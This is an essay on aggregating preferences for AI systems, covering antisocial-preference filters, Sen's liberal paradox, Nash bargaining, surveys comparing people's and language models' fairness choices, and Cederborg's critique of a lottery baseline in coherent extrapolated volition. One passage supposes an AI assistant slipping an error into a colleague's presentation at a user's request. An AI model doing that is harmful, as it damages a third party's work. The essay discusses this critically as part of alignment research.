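Dworkin wanted rights to protect people from external preferences by taking decisions away from the majority when prejudice is likely to drive them. He didn't expect politicians to ignore these preferences, because citizens vote on them and a representative who ignored them would lose the next election. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, calls such rights an output filter, because they block some results whatever people want. Harsanyi's exclusion is an input filter, which keeps some preferences out of the calculation.

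Goodin prefers input filters to rights for two reasons. Rights are supposed to protect a private sphere, but nearly everything a person does affects somebody, and defining that sphere as whatever people have a right to do is circular. He also thinks rights come too late. A state that weighs its citizens' wish to humiliate a minority has already insulted it by taking the wish seriously, even if a court later prevents the humiliation.

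Officials might use input filters to throw out whatever preferences they dislike. Goodin tries to avoid this by basing the filter on people's own preferences. Ben may be ashamed of wanting Ana to fail and wish he didn't want it, in which case ignoring the want respects his own view of himself. People may also agree to stop meddling in each other's lives if everyone else stops too. Goodin argues that even a sadist has an interest in public policy that recognises human dignity, because humiliating a person is satisfying only because people have a dignity that dogs lack.

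The appeal to shame seems the best of these, since it relies on Ben's own judgment, but it doesn't apply to people who hate without shame. As Goodin admits, mutual restraint does little for a small minority, because the majority may never need anything in return. The argument about the sadist is ingenious but not very convincing, because he can want the law to respect everyone's dignity except that of the person he has in mind.

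People also filter their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers voted on public works quite differently from how they had said they would. The good of the community came to matter more to them as the village meetings went on. He suggests barring legislators from voicing degrading preferences in debates, much as the House of Commons already forbids disrespectful use of the monarch's name. Legislators could still vote as they liked. Goodin concedes that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks such gestures matter to people's self-respect. If he is right about public discussion, an AI that infers what people want from their private messages will pick up more spite than one that infers it from their public deliberations.

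### Who decides what is antisocial?

Adding up preferences is attractive partly because nobody has to judge whether they are good ones, but excluding some of them requires that judgment. Harsanyi had no general test for which ones to exclude. He mentioned that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but without a clear criterion, and Harsanyi said that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward. Heath (1988) argued that any attempt to put Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own basic principles and would threaten individual liberty.

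In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says he does not want to install a single set of values in machines. But designing a machine to ignore envy builds in a moral view that some people reject.

However, a machine that counts envy also takes sides. Even adding up everyone's wellbeing with equal weights takes sides against a racist, who thinks that some people's wellbeing matters less. The designer has no neutral option. The objection therefore doesn't show that every preference should count, but it does give a reason to exclude as little as possible and to be open about what is excluded. Harsanyi's filter is fairly modest, because it removes a wish but still counts the person who has it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether an AI that learns values from behaviour should be much harsher and leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable.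 He doesn't think the data can answer this.

### Envy or a fair complaint?

Suppose Ana gets a bonus and Ben is unhappy about it. He may be envious, or he may object because the manager who awarded it is her uncle. His utility falls either way. If the planner ignores every such fall, it ignores a complaint about nepotism along with the envy.

Russell's formula can't distinguish the two either. Envy and pride apply to the same gap, so a person who hates being behind ($E = 0.2$) and equally hates being ahead ($P = -0.2$) looks the same as someone who doesn't care about the gap at all. It would be better to let $E$ apply only when Ben is behind and $P$ only when he is ahead. An egalitarian would then have a positive $E$ and a negative $P$, while someone who just wants to win would have a positive value for both. So it helps to know whether Ben would also object to an undeserved bonus of his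 own, though this is only a rough test, since most people are quicker to notice unfairness when they are its victims.

The effect of a rule against counting envy also depends on how envy is defined. The economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson have written of "advantageous envy", but Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, rejects the idea because he thinks that envy requires a person to see himself as inferior. If he is right, a star salesman who wants his juniors kept down isn't envious. The rule would then count his wish and exclude only the wishes of people who see themselves as inferior, who may also have the most to complain about.

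A planner can reduce this risk by checking whether Ben's complaint is true rather than weighing it as a preference. If the manager is Ana's uncle, the bonus may be unfair even if Ben is also very envious.

### What about love and moral conviction?

In his earlier essay, Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences from social utility. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he wanted to leave out all external preferences. He accepted that altruism is real, writing that parents who make sacrifices for their children are mainly trying to make the children happy and not themselves.

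Leaving out people's love for each other can lead to a choice that none of them wants. Suppose a housing office can give a flat to either a mother or her adult son. The flat would add 11 to her wellbeing or 10 to his. He wants it for himself. She also wants him to have it, because she gives his wellbeing one and a half times the weight of her own, and $1.5 \times 10$ is more than 11. If the office counts only what each of them would gain, it will give the flat to her, although both would rather it went to him.

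Counting love but not malice would solve this case, although it brings back Dworkin's problem. If Ana has ten friends who each give her wellbeing a weight of 0.1, she counts for 2 in the total and a friendless man counts for 1. It may be best to leave love out of the calculation but let people act on it. The office can offer the mother the flat and let her pass it on.

Moral convictions are often external preferences as well. A campaigner against slavery who has never been a slave wants something for other people. If the planner already counts the slaves' wellbeing, it can leave her wish out and still reach the right decision, because they have much more at stake than she does. But leaving out such wishes is a problem when the planner doesn't otherwise count those the campaigner speaks for. The animals in the valley that one group wants to dam, for example, aren't applicants or voters. If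 the planner counts only people's preferences about their own lives, it will consider the walks the conservationists would miss but not their wish to protect the otters.

### Lewd, Prude and one book

External preferences cause problems even when nobody adds up utilities. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from the idea that some matters are nobody else's business, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He shows that even a very weak guarantee that people can decide such matters for themselves can conflict with the principle that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers.

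His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. According to Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

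| Comparison | Who settles it | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads or nobody reads | Prude, as only his reading is at stake | Nobody reads |
| Lewd reads or nobody reads | Lewd, as only his reading is at stake | Lewd reads |
| Prude reads or Lewd reads | Both, as they agree | Prude reads |

Each option is worse than one of the others, so society has no best choice. This is a cycle like the majority cycle over the valley, but it arises without a vote. Sen's assumptions are also weaker than Arrow's in some respects. He allows society's ranking of two options to depend on the other options, and he needs only two people who each have the final say over one pair of options.

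Adding up utilities would break the cycle, but only by overriding somebody's rights. Suppose Lewd's utilities are 10 if Prude reads the book, 6 if Lewd reads it and 0 if nobody does, while Prude's are 10 if nobody reads it, 4 if Prude does and 0 if Lewd does. The totals are 14 for Prude reading, 10 for nobody and 6 for Lewd, so Prude has to read a book he would rather not read.

The clash disappears if we count only each man's preferences about his own reading. Prude wants to avoid the book and Lewd wants to read it, so both get what they want if Lewd reads it. Harsanyi's later filter and Dworkin's would both give this result. But when all their preferences are counted, both men still think it would be better if Prude read the book. Anyone who filters out their preferences about each other's reading has to accept that society will sometimes reject an outcome that everyone in it prefers.

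If Prude may decide whether he reads the book, perhaps he may also promise to read it in return for Lewd's promise not to. Both would be better off by their own standards, and nobody would have forced them. But once Prude has the book, he would rather leave it unread. Nobody would then read it, which is Lewd's worst outcome, so Lewd won't agree unless someone makes sure that Prude reads. A liberal could reasonably allow the deal but refuse to have anyone monitor Prude's reading.

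Another reply is that unanimous agreement doesn't always settle the matter. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the philosopher G. A. Cohen explains that the two men agree because Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, while Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Unanimity is normally persuasive because everyone gets something they want for their own lives, but here each man agrees because of what the book will do, or not do, to the other. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices.

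Robert Nozick offered a third solution, which was to stop treating rights as part of society's ranking. On his view, a right lets a person decide a matter, and society can rank only the options that remain. Prude declines the book, Lewd reads it, and there is no cycle because nobody has ranked the three outcomes on society's behalf. A follower of John Stuart Mill could add that unanimous preferences can still help determine which rights people have, but not overrule how people use them. Both men end up with an outcome they like less than another they could have had. That seems acceptable if it keeps others from deciding what one reads, and Lewd and Prude can reduce the loss by learning to care less about each other's reading.

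### The colleague who wants a rival to fail

These views lead to different decisions when, for example, an AI system assigns clients in an office. Suppose a new client would be worth 10 to Ana and 8 to Ben. Ben also has a wish of strength 4 that Ana not get the client, but he would feel only 1 of this as distress. A friend of Ben's has a wish of strength 3 that Ben get the client, but will soon forget about it.

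| What the system counts | Ana gets the client | Ben gets the client | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Ben |
| Every preference except malice | 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Ben |
| Only Ana's and Ben's own stakes | 10 | 8 | Ana |
| Their own stakes and everyone's feelings | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | Ana |

Harsanyi's original rule gives the second row. It ignores Ben's spite, but he still wins because he has a friend. Dworkin's objection to external preferences and Harsanyi's later view both lead to the third row, and Ng's view leads to the fourth. Under Ng's rule, Ben would get the client if he really felt the full 4 as distress, so he would have a reason to nurse his grudge or at least exaggerate it. Goodin would also object to the system telling Ana that Ben's dislike of her was one of the reasons she lost the client, even if she would have lost it anyway.

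Now suppose Ben asks his own AI assistant to slip an error into Ana's presentation, so that he gets a promotion instead of her. The promotion is worth 10 to him and 8 to her. Filtering out his malice doesn't help her, because his ordinary ambition is enough to make sabotage raise the total by 2.

Harsanyi could still object, because he thought we should judge rules by what would happen if everyone knew about them and followed them. If everyone knew that assistants would sabotage a colleague whenever the gains exceeded the losses, nobody could trust their own files, and there would be little point in preparing a good presentation. Someone who believes in rights can simply answer that the presentation is Ana's. Ben may refuse to help her with it or to congratulate her afterwards, but he has no say over her slides. Goodin accepts rights as a backup for cases that an input filter misses, and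 this looks like one of them.

Such a limit may be hard to build into an AI. Gabriel warns that respect for rights may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns mainly by maximising something, and that the most promising methods tend to satisfy their constraints only approximately. Even rare errors would matter a great deal to the people whose work the assistant damaged.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count antisocial preferences among the problems that arise when an AI's goal is to satisfy preferences. They propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Ana and Ben could both be victims of sabotage, so they have good reason to agree on assistants that refuse to commit it. Such an assistant refuses whether Ben is ambitious, envious or rightly angry about Ana's uncle, so it doesn't need to work out which, and it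 can tell him how to make a complaint. Agreeing on who should get the new client is harder, since both want the client and neither is wrong to.

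## How should a good be divided when nothing can be gained jointly?

Whoever assigns the new client has to disappoint either Ana or Ben. Rules for such conflicts are easiest to compare when the good can be split. Suppose Ana and Ben have ten free hours with a tutor to divide, and each hour is worth 1 to each of them. If Ana gets an hour more, Ben gets an hour less, so no division is a Pareto improvement on another.

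They could choose the division with the largest sum of utilities, which does the most good in total and is supported by Harsanyi's theorem. They could instead choose the one with the largest Nash product, the product of everyone's gains over the baseline, on the grounds that rational people would strike this bargain. The philosopher John Rawls argued for making the worst-off person as well off as possible. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing which position they would occupy, and thought they would guard against the worst one. Harsanyi imagined the same ignorance but thought people would maximise their expected utility. They could also hold a lottery for all ten hours, which would give people with equal claims equal chances.

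The table shows the results if neither gets any tutoring without an agreement.

| Rule | An hour is worth 1 to both | An hour is worth 2 to Ana, 1 to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Any division | Ana 10, Ben 0 |
| Largest product | 5 each | 5 each |
| Best for the worst-off | 5 each | Ana 3.33, Ben 6.67 |
| Equal-chance lottery | All ten to the winner | All ten to the winner |

In the last column, if Ana gets $x$ hours, the sum is $2x + (10-x) = 10 + x$, so each hour given to her instead of Ben adds 1. The product is $2x(10-x)$, which is largest at $x = 5$ because the 2 scales every option equally. The worst-off rule sets $2x$ equal to $10-x$, which gives both a utility of 6.67.

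Whether these answers are sensible depends on what the 2 means. If it reflects only an arbitrary choice of unit for Ana's scale, that choice is why the sum gives her everything and the worst-off rule takes hours away from her. The product and the lottery give the same answer on any scale. But if Ana really gets twice as much from each hour, they ignore a fact that seems relevant.

A just division may also depend on why one person gets more utility from the good than another. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes surveys that asked how to divide 12 grapefruit justly between Jones and Smith. The two men differed in only one respect, such as how much grapefruit they needed, how much they liked it, or how nutritious they believed it was. A need may justify a larger share when a strong liking doesn't, even though a utility function can assign both the same number.

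The sum, the product and the worst-off rule belong to one family, which Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, take from the economist Hervé Moulin. In its usual form, the family maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality. This is the sum at $\alpha=0$. It approaches the product as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the worst-off rule as $\alpha$ grows without limit. If an hour is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben, she gets 6.67 hours at $\alpha=0.5$, 5 at $\alpha=1$ and 4.14 at $\alpha=2$. The mathematics doesn't favour any of these values, so anyone who picks one is deciding how much inequality to accept.

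There are also simpler arguments for an equal split. It is the only division of the hours in which neither person would prefer the other's share, however much each values an hour. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) compared this test with the sum and the worst-off rule in a questionnaire. Maximizing the sum can also lead to an equal split if the planner doesn't know who values tutoring more and each extra hour helps a person less than the one before. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) extends this argument to people with different basic needs, and considers meeting those needs first and dividing the rest equally. If Ana needs four hours to pass an exam and Ben needs two, she would get six and he would get four.

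### Why multiply the gains?

Multiplying utilities may look arbitrary, but Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the rule from assumptions about two rational people who bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Their agreement shouldn't depend on the units of their utility scales, and Nash added three conditions:

1. They don't settle for one outcome if another is better for both.
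2. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally.
3. If they would choose an outcome from a long list of options, they would also choose it from a shorter list that includes it.

When each hour is worth 1 to both, the first two conditions give Ana and Ben five hours each. Doubling Ana's utilities changes only the units, so they still get five hours each.

For other cases, Nash rescaled both people's utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available outcome can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of it and a large chance of the (1, 1) outcome would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. The bargainers would choose 1 each from that set, so by the third condition they also choose the same outcome from the original options.

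In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings, and the product rule leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. Bill hands over a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, they would gain 14 and 4, which is a larger total (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56 instead of 60). The product is larger when Bill hands over the ball because this raises Jack's gain by a quarter and lowers Bill's by only a seventh.

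The third condition is open to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions leads to a rule that gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. Suppose each hour is worth the same to both, but Ben can't use more than five. Maximizing the product still gives them five hours each, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ana 6.67 and Ben 3.33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. So people who agree that a fair division is one that bargainers would accept may still disagree about whether Ben should get less because he can use less.

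Nash asked how much satisfaction rational bargainers should expect, not how much they deserve. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. If Ana is a much better negotiator than Ben, the product of their gains won't predict what they agree to, but it might still be a fair standard because it doesn't depend on her skill.

### Who sets the baseline?

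Suppose again that an hour is worth 1 to both, but Ana already has seven of the hours and Ben has three. Any other division would take hours from one of them, and that person would refuse it, so bargaining leaves them with what they already have. Nash excluded such cases because he considered only situations in which both people could gain.

If the baseline doesn't use up all the hours, the product gives each person their baseline plus half of what remains.

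| Baseline (Ana, Ben) | Hours left to bargain over | Result (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10 | 5, 5 |
| 4, 0 | 6 | 7, 3 |
| 2, 6 | 2 | 3, 7 |
| 7, 3 | 0 | 7, 3 |

Whether Ana and Ben can both gain therefore depends on both the good and the baseline. If they start with nothing, both gain from an agreement, even though there are only ten hours to divide. Anyone who can choose the baseline can get almost any division they like. Choosing the option with the largest sum avoids this problem, because subtracting people's baselines lowers every option's total by the same amount.

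Moore and colleagues don't consider the need for a baseline a significant assumption. They argue that estimating what happens without an agreement is much like estimating the value of any other option. They may be right about the estimate, but knowing that Ana will keep seven hours if the talks fail doesn't settle whether she should. Her claim to the hours is strong if she paid for them and much weaker if the tutor's office gave them to her by mistake, though her bargaining position is the same in both cases.

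The baseline could be current holdings, nothing for anyone, equal shares, or what each person could get in a fight (which rewards threats). Ana and Ben each have an interest in the choice, so neither can settle it alone. A court or an elected council may have the authority to settle it, but it will need a view about who owns what, and bargaining theory doesn't supply one. An AI system instructed to help people without leaving anyone worse off than today also relies on such a view. Its baseline is today's holdings, so it would never take an hour from Ana, however she got it.

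### An equal share or an equal chance?

If every hour is worth the same to Ana, she should be indifferent between getting five hours and entering a lottery with a 50% chance of getting all ten. An equal split makes the results fair. The lottery leaves the loser with nothing, even though the chances are fair, so someone who cares about equality will probably prefer the split.

Often, though, people's own preferences settle whether to split the good or draw lots. If each extra hour of tutoring helps less than the one before, Ana and Ben would both rather have five hours each than draw lots for all ten. If they instead have ten tablets to divide, and each needs all ten to be cured, both would rather draw lots, because five each would cure nobody.

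Now suppose only one of them can have the flat, which is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben. The rules then give Ana the following chances of getting it.

| Rule | Ana's chance | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | 10 |
| Chances in proportion to stakes | 62.5% | 8.5 |
| Largest product, or equal chances | 50% | 8 |
| Highest expected utility for the worse-off person | 37.5% | 7.5 |

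The product recommends a coin toss, and Nash noted that a fair bargain might mean letting chance decide who gains. The second row follows John Broome's suggestion that people's chances should be proportional to their claims. The last row makes Ana's and Ben's expected utilities equal. The worst-off rule gives no guidance if we apply it to results rather than expected utilities, because the loser ends up with 0 either way.

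Giving Ben an even chance lowers total utility by 2 units on average. A utilitarian can ask why we should risk giving the flat to the person who would gain less from it. One answer is that Ben's claim is weaker than Ana's but still counts for something, and maximizing total utility gives him no chance of getting the flat.

A donor heart cannot be split either. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization (2026)* describes a survey that asked community members how to weigh the aims of a policy for allocating hearts. The researchers averaged the weights. They call this method very natural because it maximises welfare, but note that there are many others. Life years gained per donor received the largest weight, 0.37, while transplant rates for disadvantaged patients received 0.1 or less. An average of 0.1 could mean that everybody gives this aim a tenth of the weight, or that one person in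 ten cares about nothing else. The policy would be the same in both cases, but in the second case the people who care only about this aim might have much more reason to object.

### What do people choose?

Moore and colleagues complain that researchers usually add up people's values without considering other methods. They tested whether people prefer the options with the largest sum or the largest product of these values. They recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and accepted only the 646 out of 3,239 who passed a test on reading charts.

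Participants imagined advising a local health department that had to choose between three proposals, each affecting three groups of 33 people. The proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, make visits cheaper or lengthen lives. Each participant saw four scenarios and chose the "best compromise" in each. In one of them, the proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

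| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. Moore and colleagues picked 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. Some participants saw only the text, while others also saw a bar chart whose areas showed the sums, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes showed the products, or both. Each version received 216 answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the same questions with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts.

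| Visual aid | People: product | People: sum | People: neither | GPT-4: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart (area) | 76% | 12% | 12% | 83% |
| 3D chart (volume) | 67% | 18% | 15% | 93% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 90% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 88% |

People favoured the product in every version. The bar chart should have increased support for the sum, but the people who saw it supported the product most. Participants seem to have found the bare numbers confusing. Without charts, 29 per cent chose the proposal that neither rule recommended. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of people without charts chose it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent of those with charts. People also favoured the product in a further set of scenarios with random values from 1 to 101.

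GPT-4 never chose the proposal with the highest sum when the rules disagreed, so it favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules picked the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 40 to 45 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when given the description of the product. Claude 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, behaved similarly. The models may have been looking for the most even proposal. In a sample answer, the earlier Claude 2.1 chose a proposal because it balanced the outcomes most evenly. Choosing this way leads to the same proposal as the product when the alternative is 101, 101 and 1, but it goes wrong if the most even proposal is bad for everyone.

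*Perceptions of Compromise* (2024), a short conference paper on this work, reports that people and capable language models both prefer the contractualist approach (the product). The full paper emphasizes the differences between people and models more. By contrast, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested chose the largest sum when the prompt asked for an allocation that was "acceptable by all", for the "most desirable" one, or simply for an allocation. Asking for fairness changed the models' choices, but they seldom matched people's. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that designers shouldn't assume a model will apply the same rule whenever it divides something.

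The choice of rule may seldom matter in practice. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral judgments, the sum and the product disagreed in 3 of 291 cases in one, 89 of 12,600 in another, and 1,521 of 98,694 in the largest. (The paper gives the last figure as 15 per cent, but it is about 1.5 per cent.) But even a small percentage could affect many people if a system makes millions of decisions.

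### Does approval make a rule right?

The experiment shows that people often reject the largest total when it leaves one group with almost nothing. It is much weaker evidence that they accept the product as a rule. With equal groups and only the values 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product strictly favour different proposals only when the choice is between giving two groups 101 and the third 1, and giving every group 51. The product favours 51 each, but so does the worst-off rule, and so might someone who had no rule in mind and took "compromise" to mean something in the middle.

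Moore and colleagues report that people preferred the product to the worst-off rule when the two gave different answers. They also compared the product with a sum that penalizes inequality, and people preferred the product whenever those two gave different answers. But when inequality had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, the product and the penalized sum always gave the same answer in the main scenarios, so the experiment can't show which one people were following.

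Some participants may even have been adding up utilities. Saving \$101 on a medical visit may not be twice as good as saving \$51. If the benefit is the square root of the saving, the even proposal totals 21.4 and the proposal with 101, 101 and 1 totals 21.1. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, found that people also treat utility itself as having declining marginal value. Their subjects first rated how good various incomes or lifespans would be, then judged distributions of those ratings. They gave less weight to differences between high ratings, even though the ratings already accounted for the declining value of money and years. If this is a mistake, it may partly explain people's support for the product.

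The experiment also didn't test the features that make the product controversial. All three groups' outcomes were in the same units, so participants never had to decide whether to ignore a real difference in how much people benefit. They also didn't have to choose a baseline. If each group already had 100 and we multiplied their final amounts instead of their gains, the product would favour the unequal proposal, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million.

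Participants also knew nothing about what the groups needed or had done. A rule that seems fair for three anonymous groups may seem unfair once people learn that one of them did most of the work. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, had already compared several rules with people's ethical judgments and studied whether needs, tastes and beliefs could justify unequal shares. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, found that people saw differences in effort as the main justification for differences in income, but disagreed strongly about rewarding innate ability.

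Schokkaert and Overlaet argue that theories of justice can't neglect a society's moral intuitions. But Caviola and Greene point out in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that when utilitarianism clashes with these intuitions, we still have to ask whether the theory or the intuition is wrong. A survey can't settle this, because a majority can approve of an unjust rule. It can help predict whether people will put up with a rule, which matters to a housing office that needs applicants to accept its decisions. But the participants in this experiment had nothing to lose, and Ben may feel differently about a rule that denies him the flat.

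## Can a minority capture the compromise?

When Ana and Ben bargained over hours with a tutor, the result depended on the baseline. In a bargain among everybody, one possible baseline is a lottery in which a person picked at random becomes dictator if people fail to agree. This seems fair because everyone has the same chance of being picked, and it gives everyone a reason to settle because the dictator may be someone else. But if a few people want to hurt all the others, the others might give up almost everything to avoid the draw.

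### A parliament that bargains under a lottery

The idea comes from the separate problem of how one person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Suppose someone gives egoism a probability of 90 per cent and utilitarianism 10 per cent. She would mostly live for herself, but might donate part of her income, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away their votes on other issues to get this. Under majority rule, the egoist delegates could ignore them. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain in the belief that an action with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of happening, although the action with the most votes in fact always wins.

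Newberry and Ord developed the proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They prefer not to call it "random dictator" voting, because the delegates negotiate first and may all vote for a compromise. But what a delegate can demand still depends on the lottery among delegates that would decide the outcome without a deal.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page about Yudkowsky's proposal, applied the parliament to people instead of theories. It used this to explain why a small group with strong feelings needn't fear the majority. If vegans care intensely about animals, and hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting animals, the vegans can use their bargaining power to protect them and succeed.

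### One per cent against everyone else

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that a small group can use the same power to do harm. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want them punished as severely as possible. The fanatics' delegates believe that each vote for this punishment has some chance of bringing it about. They will change their votes only if most of the heretics' delegates join them in voting for a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates agree because they don't want to risk the greatest one. How bad the lesser punishment can be depends only on how much worse the greatest one is, and a very capable AI could think of something much worse.

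Yudkowsky accepted the objection and put numbers on it in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are hostile. If the lot falls on one of them, each of the others gets −100. If it falls on anybody else, each gets at most +1. Without an agreement, the most that the majority can expect is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01.$$

A future worth nothing to them is slightly better than this, so they would let the hostile 1 per cent have all the world's resources in return for a promise to do no harm.

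Yudkowsky chose these figures as an illustration, not as estimates. If a share $p$ of people are hostile and the harm they would do is $h$ times as bad as the best alternative is good, the majority's baseline is $(1-p) - ph$. It falls below zero when $h > (1-p)/p$.

| Hostile share | Baseline if harm is −1 | Baseline if harm is −10 | Baseline if harm is −100 | Harm that brings the baseline to zero |
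|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 | −9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −9,999 |

One of Cederborg's readers pointed out that the problem can arise with just five people, one of them a sadist. Suppose the five draw lots for who decides how they spend the afternoon. The other four would choose cake, which is worth 1 to each of them. The sadist would have them spanked, which is worth −5 to each. Each of the four can expect $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ from the draw, so they would all rather go without cake than take part.

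The baseline sets the worst deal the majority would accept, but they might get a better one. The people who can extract the most from them are those who want almost nothing except to do harm. Suppose one person in a hundred is hostile, but would also enjoy having the world's resources spent on a monument to himself. He gets nothing he wants if someone else wins the draw. If a monument that used up everything would please him as much as hurting everyone, the deal with the largest Nash product gives him only 2 per cent of the resources. If it would please him a fiftieth as much, he gets about half. If it would please him less than a hundredth as much, no monument would persuade him to give up the draw, and the others must choose between the draw and some lesser harm.

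The fanatics' influence comes from how much everyone else fears them, so they have it even if Newberry and Ord are right that a theory can't gain influence in their parliament by treating more decisions as high-stakes. The problem hardly arises when one person is choosing between moral theories, because few people give any credence to a theory that requires causing as much suffering as possible. But a parliament of all humanity has to include everyone, even people who want to cause that suffering.

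In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Thomas Cederborg writes that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, which he takes as a sign of how hard it is to check such proposals. The timing is about right counting from Bostrom's post, but Arbital didn't apply the parliament to people until 2016. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot this kind of flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to build such a system.

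### Does anyone want to do that much harm?

Bluffing wouldn't help the fanatics if the AI knows what people really want. The baseline depends on what each person would do as dictator, and someone who was only pretending wouldn't go through with the harm. Sincere fanatics don't need to make credible threats, because the baseline already reflects the harm they would do. However, a group might gain power by making its members sincerely hostile. If a sect taught its children to want heretics tormented, it would have a stronger bargaining position a generation later.

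One reply to Cederborg is that no human being wants harm this much. On this view, people's values differ only within the limits of a common human nature, so someone who says he wants to torment the rest of us has probably misunderstood himself. Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to correct such mistakes. In Arbital's account, a man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Another, who thinks he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness, might change his mind if he saw how bitter he is towards the people who wear them.

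Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents a person's reflective wishes perfectly, so he doesn't try to show that hatred would survive reflection. But he points out that many people have held, as a moral conviction, that heretics deserve eternal torture. Such a conviction may be harder to remove than a grudge, because the person who holds it thinks he is being good. Someone who believes that God will punish heretics may not be willing to order the punishment himself, though. Some of those who burned heretics thought they were saving souls, and better information might correct that belief. Nobody knows how many people would still want the punishment after learning everything relevant, but it could be far fewer than 1 per cent.

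With fewer hostile people, the harm has to be more extreme for the argument to work. If the worst possible future is only a thousand times as bad for someone as the best is good, a hostile share below one in 1,001 can't push her baseline below zero. Cederborg assumes in effect that there is no such limit. To illustrate a "lesser" punishment, he imagines an AI that creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic to care about and torments them all for $10^{15}$ years.

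Harm seems easier to produce than benefit, at least today. A house takes months to build and an hour to burn down, and most people would refuse a day of agony even in return for many pleasant days. But a powerful AI might find ways to make life much better than anything we know, which would narrow the gap. If the best future were as good as the worst is bad, a hostile 1 per cent would lower the baseline only to 0.98.

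These doubts make complete capture less likely, but the lottery is still not a sensible baseline. Its designers would be risking the whole outcome on an estimate of how many fanatics there are, when they could choose a different baseline.

### What would another baseline cost?

Dropping the lottery and letting the majority decide would leave the fanatics powerless. But as Cederborg notes, any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Bostrom's lottery was meant to solve this problem.

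Non-interference looks more promising as a baseline. If people fail to agree, each gets an equal share of resources to use as they like, as long as they leave each other alone. The fanatics can't lower anybody's baseline, because they couldn't punish heretics without an agreement. But interference is hard to define when neighbours share air and water, and the valley that one group wants to dam and another wants to leave wild can't be divided into harmless private shares.

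A hostile person could also create new victims within his own share. The Arbital page describes a related concern, a case in which 90 per cent of people would happily create artificial people and mistreat them. Protecting only the parties to the bargain leaves these victims unprotected and lets the hostile person extract concessions from anyone who cares about them. Vegans would lose the power the lottery gave them, since animals aren't parties to the agreement and people who hurt animals would be using their own shares.

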